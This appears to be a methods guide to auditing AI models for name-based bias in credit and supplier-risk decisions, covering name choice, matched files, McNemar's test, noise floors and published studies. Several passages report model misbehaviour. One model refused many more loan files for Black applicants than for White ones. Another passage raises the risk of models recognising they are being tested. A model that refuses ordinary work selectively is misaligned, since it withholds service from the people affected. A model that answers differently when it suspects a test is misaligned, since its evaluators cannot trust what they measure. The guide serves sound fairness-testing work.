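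*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. The banks should have treated these companies differently, because each company's country was a recorded fact that they were supposed to consider under the rules. However, the audit had limited ability to detect differences, because about 75% of the banks had ignored even a harmless preliminary inquiry.

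### Testing people and testing models

An audit of human decision-makers measures the final outcome for an applicant in a real process, such as whether an employer calls back or a bank offers an account. A test of a model measures only one step in such a process. If the model rates Karimov Fittings medium risk, a reviewer may overrule the rating, follow it or never read it, and the test doesn't measure which of these happens. Auditing the bank's staff would also provide a baseline for the model's results, because a model with a small name effect may still be less biased than the people it replaces.

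A tester has far more control over an experiment on a model than over one on people. Hanson and colleagues could write to each loan officer only twice, and they varied the greeting and phrasing so that the officer would not notice the experiment. The two emails therefore differed in more than the name. A model that starts each run in a fresh session has no memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same file 50 times under each of 40 names and change nothing else. The tester can also save the model's stated reasons, whereas an employer who never calls an applicant back gives none.

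Model tests also don't take up the time of people who didn't agree to take part. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, which is one reason Findley and colleagues registered real companies for the bank audit.

Models have almost certainly been trained on text about the famous audits, so they may recognize a prompt that compares Emily with Lakisha as a discrimination test. Whether this changes their answers is uncertain, but it is still sensible to reduce the risk by choosing new names and showing the model one applicant at a time.

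### A swap of college names

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, applied the same idea to Upstart, an automated online lender whose credit model used applicants' education. The group requested quotes for a $30,000 loan for one invented applicant and changed only the college. It reported that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the conclusion and pointed to its own regular fair-lending tests, whose results it shared with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

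The two sides were answering different questions. Swapping the college on one profile can show that the college changed that applicant's price, but finding out whether the model disadvantaged Black borrowers overall requires results from many real borrowers. Upstart designed its model to use education, but a language model given a whole credit file also receives the college name, so the tester should swap colleges, employers and neighborhoods as well as applicants' names.

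### Choosing personal names

A test needs several names for each group because results can vary widely from one pair of names to another. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, employers called back 7.9% of applicants named Emily and 9.6% of those named Ebony. Comparing only those two names would have suggested a preference for Black applicants, while comparing only Brad (15.9%) and Rasheed (3.0%) would have suggested a fivefold preference for White ones. Chance may explain much of this spread, since each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance when testing a model, but a real difference between two names may still have nothing to do with the group. Ten names per group is a reasonable start. Pelosio and colleagues used ten for each nationality, split equally between women's and men's names, and drew from the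 list at random three times for each question.

Population records are a good source of candidate names. Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names whose frequencies differed most by race in Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people didn't recognize as Black names. Hanson and colleagues later chose names from New York birth records and the census for their audit of loan officers, and their list includes Jerome. If some loan officers didn't infer race from the name, the audit would have understated the effect of race.

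A tester should also ask the model what it infers from each name, in a separate session so that the question can't influence the ratings. If the model doesn't associate a name with the intended group, an unchanged rating is weak evidence of how it treats that group. Some names belong to several groups. Pelosio and colleagues cite Mohammed, which people associate with the Middle East but which is now among the most commonly registered names in Britain.

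Names also suggest social class. In Massachusetts, 91.7% of girls with the audit's White names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of girls with its Black names. That 31-point gap was more than twice the 14-point gap between White and Black girls in general. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class explained their result and found that names with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks within any group. With at most nine names in each group, the check could have missed a moderate effect. A tester can reduce the problem by pairing names with similar percentages, such as Carrie (80.7%) and Aisha (77.2%), and avoiding pairs such as Sarah (97.9%) and Latonya (31.3%).

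Gender is easy to balance, but testers often overlook age. Pairing a name popular among grandparents with one popular among students also changes the applicant's apparent age, a protected characteristic under US credit law. Hanson and colleagues drew first names from boys born in 1990, who were about 22 when the emails went out. Paired names can also differ in the religion or national origin they suggest. Hanson and colleagues removed most first names of Muslim or Jewish origin, and chose three of their five White surnames by a looser rule because many of the most distinctively White ones were German.

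A name's frequency, length, script and token count matter more for models than for people. The tester can roughly estimate frequency by counting how often each name appears in a large sample of web text, since birth records may be a poor guide to training data. Token counts have to come from the tested model's own tokenizer, because a list balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. Names should all be in the same script unless the tester wants to study the effect of script.

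No list will match perfectly on all of these features. Where names can't be matched, the tester should include common and rare, short and long names in each group, so that comparisons within the group can show whether these features matter. The tester should also pair each first name with several surnames. Hanson and colleagues always paired Jamal with Washington and Zachary with Miller, so the effect of the first name cannot be separated from that of the surname.

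### Choosing company names

Invented company names work well for testing how a model responds to what a name merely suggests, such as the owner's origin. The tester has to search company registers and the web first, because an invented name is often already in use. The four-letter acronyms in the bank audit are about as neutral as a company name can be, though even a random acronym can match a stock ticker.

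Testing recall requires real names, but models associate those names with real facts. If a tester puts Wirecard's name on the accounts of a healthy pipe manufacturer, the model may lower the company's rating because its training data covered Wirecard's fraud or because the file contradicts that data. One remedy is to use real companies only in tasks where outside knowledge should make no difference, such as checking whether a table adds up. Another is to pair real companies of the same size, sector and country, one famous and one obscure, and give both the same invented figures.

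Fame, sector and country need separate swaps. "Tashkent Pipe Trading" and "Oxford Biosciences" differ in both place and sector, so a gap between their ratings could come from either or both. Comparing "Tashkent Pipe Trading" with "Oxford Pipe Trading" changes only the place in the name, and comparing "Oxford Pipe Trading" with "Oxford Biosciences" changes only the sector. If the file also describes a pipe trader, the description has to change with the sector so that it doesn't contradict the new name.

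### Building the documents

Real files are the best starting point, because an invented file tends to contain only the facts its author thought of. Bertrand and Mullainathan began with résumés that job seekers had posted more than six months earlier. They removed the names and contact details, then swapped the résumés between Boston and Chicago, replacing schools and employers with local equivalents. A bank can do something similar with closed loan files, if its privacy rules allow it and nobody can recognize the customers afterwards.

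Next, the tester lists every place where the old name has left a trace. Hanson and colleagues put the sender's name in the email address, in the signature and in the name shown in the inbox. A loan file has many more such places:

- account holders' names on bank statements, payslips and tax forms
- pronouns, titles, initials and signatures
- relatives and guarantors with the same surname
- web domains, stock tickers, abbreviations and product names
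- filenames and document properties

Automatic replacement easily breaks grammar. Pelosio and colleagues changed "the Italian father" to "Paolo's father", since a simple substitution would have produced "the Paolo father". After the swap, the tester should run a file comparison on the two versions, account for every difference, and search the new version for the old surname.

Some swaps create impossible combinations, such as a company with a registration number from the wrong country or a man whose file includes maternity pay. The tester should fix these files or drop them. Unusual but possible combinations, such as a director with an Uzbek surname who has always lived in Leeds, should stay, because removing them would leave only files in which the name agrees with the stereotype.

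Addresses need particular care because they carry information of their own. The tester keeps the address fixed when testing the name, but when testing the neighborhood, keeps the applicant the same and changes the address, for instance by giving a mortgage file a different census tract.

The set also needs borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision. If an applicant has no income and three defaults, a model will refuse the loan under any name, just as most employers in the résumé audit called none of the applicants. The tester can make a borderline case by changing one relevant fact, such as the debt-to-income ratio, in steps until the model approves the file in about half of its runs.

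While making that adjustment, the tester should use a placeholder or a name that is not in the test. If the tester instead selects files that the model approved once under the name Bradley, some of those approvals will have been due to chance, so the next name will seem to do worse even if the model ignores names.

The set should also include clear cases. In the résumé audit, the racial gap was 2.3 percentage points for weaker résumés and 4.1 for stronger ones, because better qualifications helped White applicants more. Results from borderline files also overstate how often a name would change a decision in everyday work, so the tester has to report them separately or weight them by how common such files are.

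### Short templates and full files

A short template puts the name into a few sentences, such as "Karimov Fittings makes pipe fittings and has traded for six years. Rate its risk." A tester can easily fill one template with thousands of names and be sure that nothing else has changed. But the name makes up a large share of the text, and the model has little other evidence to use. A full file contains more evidence, which might reduce the name's effect.

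More context doesn't always have that effect. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend zip codes in four American cities to home buyers described as Black, Hispanic or White, or with no race stated. The shortest prompt gave no preferences. Longer prompts added preferences about budget, commute or walkability, and the longest also invited the model to infer the buyer's priorities. Some models steered buyers toward areas with more residents of the buyer's own race even with the shortest prompt, and more models usually did so when the prompt included preferences. The prompts stated race outright and the models are now old, so the study is only indirect evidence about how names affect current systems.

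Pelosio and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their stereotype questions, where the models' bias almost disappeared once the text supplied the answer. The two results are compatible if the kind of context matters more than the amount. A name has little influence when the facts settle the question, but it may affect how the model interprets vague details, such as a wish for a "safe" area or a note about "unusual" payments. A sensible plan is to use templates to find names that change the model's judgments, then estimate the size of the effect on full files like those the model handles at work.

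### A supplier file in six versions

In the Bradley Fittings file, for example, the tester first replaces the company's name with "Company A" and adds late tax filings until the model rates the supplier low risk in about half of its runs and medium risk in the rest. Every version then keeps the same business facts: the product, six years of trading, audited accounts in US dollars, the late filings and no sanctions match. The file identifies the two directors only by role, so their names can't clash with the company's.

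| Version | Company name | Registered in | Changes from version 1 | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bradley Fittings | United Kingdom | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Benson Fittings | United Kingdom | Company name, email domain, filename | Country, business facts |
| 3 | Karimov Fittings | United Kingdom | Company name, email domain, filename | Country, business facts |
| 4 | Ergashev Fittings | United Kingdom | Company name, email domain, filename | Country, business facts |
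| 5 | Bradley Fittings | Uzbekistan | Country, address, phone number, registration number, tax office | Company name, business facts |
| 6 | Karimov Fittings | Uzbekistan | All of the changes in versions 3 and 5 | Business facts |

Versions 1 and 2 show how much the rating changes between two ordinary English surnames. Comparing versions 3 and 4 tests whether the model's recall of the presidential family affects the rating. If both Uzbek surnames raise the rating by clearly more than the difference between the two English ones, adding a rare English surname would help show whether origin or rarity is responsible.

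A higher rating in version 5 than in version 1 may be acceptable, since the file states the country of registration. To see whether the name still matters once the country is known, the tester uses version 6 and compares the gap between versions 5 and 6 with the gap between versions 1 and 3. If Karimov raises the rating in the British file but not in the Uzbek one, the model may have been using the name to guess at a foreign connection.

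Two Uzbek surnames are too few to support a conclusion about Uzbek names in general. Using ten English and ten Uzbek surnames, each in both countries, raises the number of versions from six to 40. The tester should build all 40 from each of several supplier files, in case the result depends on something peculiar to pipe fittings.

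## Measuring the effect of a name swap

After running the 40 versions of the supplier file, the tester can summarize the ratings in several ways. Two measures calculated from the same ratings can lead to different conclusions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rates | Share of files denied or flagged under one set of names, minus the share under the other | Checking whether one group does worse overall | Changes in opposite directions cancel out |
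| Flip rate | Share of matched pairs whose two versions get different decisions | Checking whether individual outcomes depend on the name | Includes changes due to chance |
| Score shift | Average difference in a rating, such as 1 to 10 | Models that grade files instead of deciding them | The shift may never cross the cutoff that matters |
| Probability shift | Change in the probability the model gives to an answer such as "approve" | Finding effects too small to change many decisions | Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities |

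Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used a version of the last measure in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a Bank of England study. They forced Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to answer a mortgage application with either A (approve) or B (deny), then subtracted its raw score for B from its raw score for A. This margin can be smaller for one name even when the model approves both versions. If a provider hides the raw scores, the tester can run each version 50 times and count the approvals. Models that reason before answering usually need repeated runs too, because the reasoning has mostly determined the answer before the model writes the final letter.

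### When the gap and the flip rate disagree

Suppose two models each decide 1,000 matched pairs of loan files. The first denies 16 applicants only under name set A and none only under name set B. The second denies 208 only under set A and 192 only under set B. Both models have a denial rate 1.6 percentage points higher under set A, but the second gave 400 applicants a different decision depending on the name. Unless chance explains most of those 400, the second model is treating people arbitrarily, and approving some applicants because of their names does not help those it denied because of theirs.

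In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign an urgency level to emergency patients, then changed each patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed the level in 43.8% of pairs, almost as often against women as against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed it in only 12.0% of pairs, but gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Because Nemotron looks worse by flip rate and DeepSeek looks worse by direction, testers should report the number of changes in each direction so that readers can calculate both measures.

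### McNemar's test

In another invented example, a lender runs each of 1,000 different loan files through a model twice, once with a name from set A and once with a name from set B. The model denies only the set A version in 28 pairs and only the set B version in 12. These 40 pairs are discordant, meaning their two versions receive different decisions. The denial rate is 1.6 percentage points higher under set A, because the difference of 16 denials is out of 1,000 files.

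McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs. If the names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 40 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 has a probability of about 0.017, which is the p-value. A quick approximation is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here that gives 16/√40, or 2.53, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

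The coin-toss calculation gives fewer false alarms than its intended limit allows, so it also misses more real effects than a less strict test would. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, examined 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and found an average false alarm rate of 2.0%, against an intended limit of 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the result and gives 0.012 in the lender's case.

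A p-value does not give the size of the effect, so the tester also needs an interval. If b and c are the two discordant counts and n is the number of pairs, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the lender, the range is about 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The names probably affect denials, but the data are consistent with anything from a trivial gap to almost three extra denials per hundred applicants.

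Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test had a much more even split. Of 1,500 pairs, Gemma approved 12 only under the White-associated name and 10 only under the Black-associated one (p = 0.83). These counts give an interval of about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points for the difference in approval rates.

### How many pairs a test needs

The tester can estimate the number of pairs in advance with a formula that Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, an online guide, takes from a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor:

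n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

Here d is the expected share of discordant pairs and g is the smallest gap worth detecting, both as fractions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g if it exists. If 5% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 2-percentage-point gap takes about 980 pairs.

Halving the gap to 1 point raises the number of pairs needed to about 3,900. If the share of discordant pairs doubles to 10% while the gap stays at 2 points, the test needs about 1,960 pairs. Random changes in a model's answers therefore increase the number of pairs needed, because they add discordant pairs without widening the gap.

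### The noise floor

The noise floor is the flip rate between identical runs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it by running 16 invented medical cases ten times each, unchanged. Their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of runs of the same case. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An earlier set of only four cases gave an estimate of 13.6% for the main model, so a handful of cases is too few to measure the floor well.

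The floor also depended on the question. Haiku's answers were inconsistent 2.2% of the time on whether to send a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% of the time on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. A compliance prompt about "unusual" payments may produce inconsistent answers for the same reason if it doesn't define "unusual".

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero does not always remove the noise. Doing so made three of four small models on the researchers' own computer fully repeatable, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave different answers between repeat runs in 2.3% of comparisons. If the bank runs its system at a higher temperature, a test at zero also measures a different system from the one it uses to decide cases.

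Subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give the size of the name effect. Suppose a model approves a file with probability p under one name and q under another. The two versions then get different decisions with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two identical runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p) under the first name and 2q(1 − q) under the second. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, it follows that

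expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

Because the effect is squared, a 10-point change in the chance of approval adds only 1 point to the flip rate. If the chance of approval rises from 50% to 60%, the swapped versions disagree half the time, as often as two identical runs under the first name. A tester who compared only those two figures would conclude that the name had no effect. Comparing the approval rates would show the full 10-point difference.

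In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models in ten fields, including lending and finance. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average, while trivial edits, such as a changed punctuation mark or a synonym, changed about 5%. They infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. That may be true, but a rate below that of trivial edits is weak evidence for it. They also gave each model only ten cases per field for each type of swap, so a single changed decision moved the rate for that field and swap by 10 percentage points.

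### Placebo swaps

Even a flip rate well above the floor may be unrelated to the group a name suggests, because the model may react to any new name. A placebo swap checks for this by replacing a name with another from the same group, as in versions 1 and 2 of the supplier file.

Young and Matthews ran both controls on Gemini 3 Flash. The urgency level differed in 0.4% of pairs when the input was identical, in 18.5% when they changed the patient's name to another of the same gender and race, and in 11.7% when they changed the name and gender together. Without the same-gender swap, the 11.7% would look like a large gender effect. The 0.4% is only a rough floor because the identical runs used a different hosting service from the main test, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two swaps.

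The same placebo swap changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, not far below the 12.0% changed by swapping name and gender together. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of a gender effect. The placebo changes were evenly split between more and less urgent, while the changes from the gender swap mostly disadvantaged women.

Other harmless edits help show whether the model is sensitive to names in particular. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, included name pairs from the same group and pairs matched on frequency. It also swapped an adjective or an institution while keeping the person's name. A finance tester could change "yearly" to "annual" in the supplier file, but should be wary of swapping institutions, which may carry their own associations.

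When a test compares more than two groups, its noise floor should be the spread across the same number of identical runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that an earlier draft used only two. They divided the spread between the highest and lowest scores across six groups by the difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4 and read it as substantial disparity. But six random scores spread further than two, by a factor of about 2.25 if the noise follows a bell curve.

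### Names and files as samples

The names and files in a test are samples, so the full supplier test uses ten surnames per group and several files. Running one file 1,000 times with the surnames Bradley and Karimov does not produce 1,000 independent observations.

Running each name more times doesn't make up for testing too few names. Suppose a tester uses ten names per group and runs each 1,000 times, and the model flags about 30% of the files. If the flag rates of individual names typically differ from their group's average by 6 percentage points, the measured gap between groups is uncertain by about 5 points either way, however many times the tester runs each name. Treating the 10,000 runs per group as independent would wrongly put that uncertainty at about 1.3 points.

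*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes this error in its own analysis, which had counted three runs of each of eight cases as 24 independent results. Correcting the error removed one of the study's main findings.

A simple remedy is to average the repeated runs first, so that each file or name contributes one number, and then compare those numbers. When both names and files vary, a mixed-effects regression can estimate how much of the variation comes from each and widen the interval accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used this method to test five models on hiring, lending and medical triage with 40 names. They also repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn and found that no single name produced the whole result.

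McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. It is valid for the lender's 1,000 pairs because each came from a different file. If the tester had made them from 20 files with 50 pairs of names each, the discordant pairs would cluster in a few borderline files and the p-value would be too small.

### Many comparisons

A bank that tests five groups on four products makes 20 comparisons. If names have no effect, each comparison still has a 5% chance of looking significant, and the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the comparisons are independent. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests, so about 16 false positives would be expected at the 5% level without a correction.

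Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 20 p-values, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Holm suits a test where one positive result would take a model out of use, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for problems to investigate.

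Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a name effect is statistically significant. In Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test, models rated applications with Black-associated names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White-associated names. The 95% interval, 0.016 to 0.074, excludes zero, but after correction for the 36 planned comparisons, neither this difference nor any of the others was significant.

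The tester has to decide which comparisons to group together before seeing the results. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping afterwards because the original one counted some data twice. They disclosed the change and reported the results under each approach. Four findings survived under the new grouping, six under the original one and three under a stricter correction. A tester could make the model look better or worse by reporting only the most convenient number.

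### Setting a tolerance and testing for equality

A test may find no significant difference only because it was small. If a lender runs 100 pairs and the model denies three only under set A and one only under set B, the gap of 2 percentage points is not significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the model could be denying six more applicants in every hundred under set A.

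To support a claim that names make little difference, the tester has to set a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one just wide enough to pass. The tolerance should be based on the consequences for applicants. If a lender receives 50,000 applications a year from people with set A names, a 1-point gap means about 500 extra denials. Meeting the tolerance doesn't make a gap lawful, and a lender that finds a consistent 0.5-point gap in credit decisions should still look for the cause.

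An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out gaps larger than the tolerance in either direction. At the 5% level, the model passes if the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at 5%. For the lender with 28 and 12 discordant pairs, the interval is about 0.6 to 2.6 points. The gap is statistically significant, but the model would still pass if the tolerance were 3 points, though not if it were 2. Tripathy and Buckmann set no tolerance, but their counts would have passed with one of 1 point.

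Vohra and Ravikiran took their tolerance from an earlier study of charitable aid, which had found a gap of 0.090 rating points between Black and White names. Their hiring data ruled out a gap above 0.084, which is only just within that tolerance. Any effect on hiring ratings was therefore smaller than in the earlier study, but the result doesn't show that it was harmless.

Adding an artificial gap of known size to the scores shows how small a gap a test can detect. In one study of triage rankings, the test recovered an added gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. A tester can run the same check by lowering the scores under one set of names by a known amount and repeating the analysis.

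A non-inferiority test is one-sided and checks only that one option is not worse than another by more than a set margin. A bank might use one to check whether a model misses more listed people than its existing rule. Huyut used a 2-point margin for this in sanctions screening, but an error in building the test customers reversed the result. For names, a two-sided test is usually better because a lender must not favor either group.

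### What a reviewer should look for

Someone reviewing a finished test should check for these failures:

- The files are all easy. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.
- The tester used one prompt. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5% in Young and Matthews's test.
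- Each group has one name, or the test uses only one kind of cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways.
- The groups saw different files. In a side test by Vohra and Ravikiran, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names 3.43, but the Black names had landed on weaker applications. On shared applications, the gap almost disappeared.
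- The prompt changed for one group. After a model declined a request in a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, they reissued it with extra wording in one condition only, which spoiled two results that had looked like signs of bias.
- The model changed during the test. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the tester should alternate the name sets in random order, record the time of each run and repeat the test after an update.
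- The tester dropped answers that the software could not read. If a model refuses or rambles more often under some names, dropping those answers hides the effect. Huyut counted them as escalations, the safe default in a sanctions queue, and excluded one model after a pilot in which only 59.3% of its answers were readable.

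## Testing credit decisions

A loan file can indicate an applicant's race to a model by stating it, by giving a name that suggests it, or by describing the neighborhood. Researchers have tested all three cues, but the effect of one doesn't reliably predict the effect of another, so measuring the effect of names requires a test that changes the name.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested all three cues on the same loans. Their first paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), started from 1,000 real mortgage applications. They made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790), and gave all 6,000 to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They asked it whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. The revised paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025),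 adds versions that signal race by name or by city. The table shows the gaps between Black and White applicants. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| How the file signaled race | Approval rate, Black minus White | Interest rate, Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 points | +35 basis points |
| Applicant's name | −1.3 points | +10 basis points |
| City | −0.3 points (not significant) | +6 basis points |

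### Race stated outright

Describing an applicant as Black lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval rate was 13.3 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, and the interest rate was 47 basis points higher, which adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

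Bowen and colleagues ran the same prompts on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight quoted higher rates to Black applicants. The approval gaps varied more, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of the applications, leaving almost no room for a gap. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of the applications describing a Black applicant, but to nearly all of those describing a White one. In a real queue, the unanswered files, almost all from Black applicants, would have waited for a member of staff.

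The higher rates do not seem to reflect a real difference in risk. In conference slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report on 1,000 approved loans for which they knew the borrower's actual race. After adjustment for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value, GPT-4 Turbo quoted Black borrowers 43 basis points more when the prompt disclosed race. Without that disclosure, the difference was about 5 basis points and could have been due to chance. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, but this comparison is imprecise, and the data would fit a delinquency rate for Black borrowers from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher than for White borrowers.

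When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. The researchers tried both instructions only on files that stated race, so the results don't show whether either would reduce gaps linked to names.

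Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also stated the applicant's race, but used 197 simulated applicants and five open models from 2024. One version of the prompt included only race and credit score. A fuller version added income, loan amount, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and the debt-to-income ratio. A further test replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black. The table shows the average extra interest for the Black or Howard applicant, in basis points.

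| Model | Credit score only, race stated | Fuller file, race stated | Fuller file, university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 | +16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +20 | +14 | +1 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 | +12 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 | +12 |

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that more information about the applicant narrows the gap. With more information, the two rates differed less often in four of the five models, but the average gap grew in Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+ and changed direction in Command R. The university results are harder to attribute to race, because Brigham Young belongs to the Mormon church and the swap therefore also changes the applicant's likely religion.

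They also adjusted the models' internal representations directly, which shrank the average gap by about a third, and by around 70% in the best cases. They chose the strength of the adjustment using the same applicants they used to measure the improvement, so the gap might shrink somewhat less for new applicants.

When a file states race, more recent models often favor Black applicants instead. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 models rate an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, varying the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education but keeping the finances the same. White men without degrees received the lowest average rating, 75.87, and Black women with degrees received the highest, 2.94 points higher. Fourteen of the 18 models, though not Claude Sonnet 5, rated Black applicants above White ones.

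Three separate effects account for almost the whole gap, rather than the special penalty for White men without degrees that the paper's title could suggest. On average, a degree added 1.54 points, being Black added 0.94 and being a woman added 0.53, for a total of 3.01. About half of the gap therefore comes from education, which is not a protected characteristic under US credit law.

Chupilkin's applicants had no names, so the results do not measure name effects. A name can affect a rating through race only if the model infers the race and then uses it in the rating. Stating the race skips the inference and leaves out other information a name carries, such as social class or a resemblance to someone famous. It also makes the purpose of the test easy to guess, since few real files introduce someone as "a young White man" and then give his citizenship and education. The study also used a single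 set of finances and no approval cutoff, so it cannot show whether anyone would have lost a loan.

### Race signaled by a name

For their name test, Bowen and colleagues used names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had associated with Black or White Americans. The approval gap of 1.3 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.3. Their regression accounts for differences between loans but not between individual names, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. As with stated race, the gaps were widest for applicants with low credit scores.

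This gap is similar in size to the unexplained gap among human lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk explains most of the racial difference in mortgage denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 points. Risk factors the researchers could not observe explain at least some of that gap. In the name test, the two versions of each application differed only in the name, so differences in risk cannot explain the result.

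Later name-swap tests of lending have found less. Morla and colleagues gave 12 loan files to Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. No lending result survived correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku's loan-pricing scores varied less across the six groups than they would be expected to vary across six repeated runs under one name. The four results that did survive all came from hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each. Twelve files are too few to rule out a modest effect on loans.

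Vohra and Ravikiran ran the most relevant test for a lender choosing a model today. They compared two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 12 consumer credit files under 40 names, once as a rating and once as a yes-or-no decision. They found no significant gap in approvals. Black-associated names had a slight advantage in ratings, but it was no longer significant after correction and was about the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

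The models probably did not treat applicants equally because they had recognized a test. Vohra and Ravikiran later asked them, in an open question, what a request had been for. The models never described a request with only one application as a bias test, but they did so 89% of the time when the request had shown four identical applications under different names.

The result on approvals offers limited reassurance, because the average approval rate of about 56% doesn't show how many of the credit files were close calls. If the models always approved seven of the 12 files and always rejected the other five, the average would be about the same, but no name could change a decision. A lender would need to see the approval rate for each file to rule this out. The study also switched off the models' reasoning where possible, while a lender may well leave it on.

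The Bank of England test of Gemma 3 12B, described earlier, also found almost equal approvals under Black and White names. No published name-swap test of loan decisions appears to cover the stronger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released since Vohra and Ravikiran's study.

### Race signaled by a neighborhood

Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of city by comparing the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. City is a strong cue for race in Georgia, where the two cities are 92.3% and 10.3% Black, but almost meaningless in Montana, where the figures are 1.2% and 0.6%. The average gap of 6 basis points includes both kinds of state, so it probably understates the gap in a segregated metropolitan area.

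Agarwal and colleagues used a much more direct cue. They started with home-purchase applications that real lenders had denied in 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All came from census tracts (areas of a few thousand residents) that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. For each application, they found a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income. They then copied the application and changed only the two lines giving the tract's relative income and percentage of minority residents.

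This produced 8,373 matched pairs. Four small open models decided both versions of every pair under four prompts, for 267,936 decisions in total. The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders use in their reports. The researchers compared the results separately for each state and minority group, which gives 15 comparisons per model. The table shows the results under the ordinary prompt.

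| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Comparisons with significantly more denials for minority tracts | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial for minority tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
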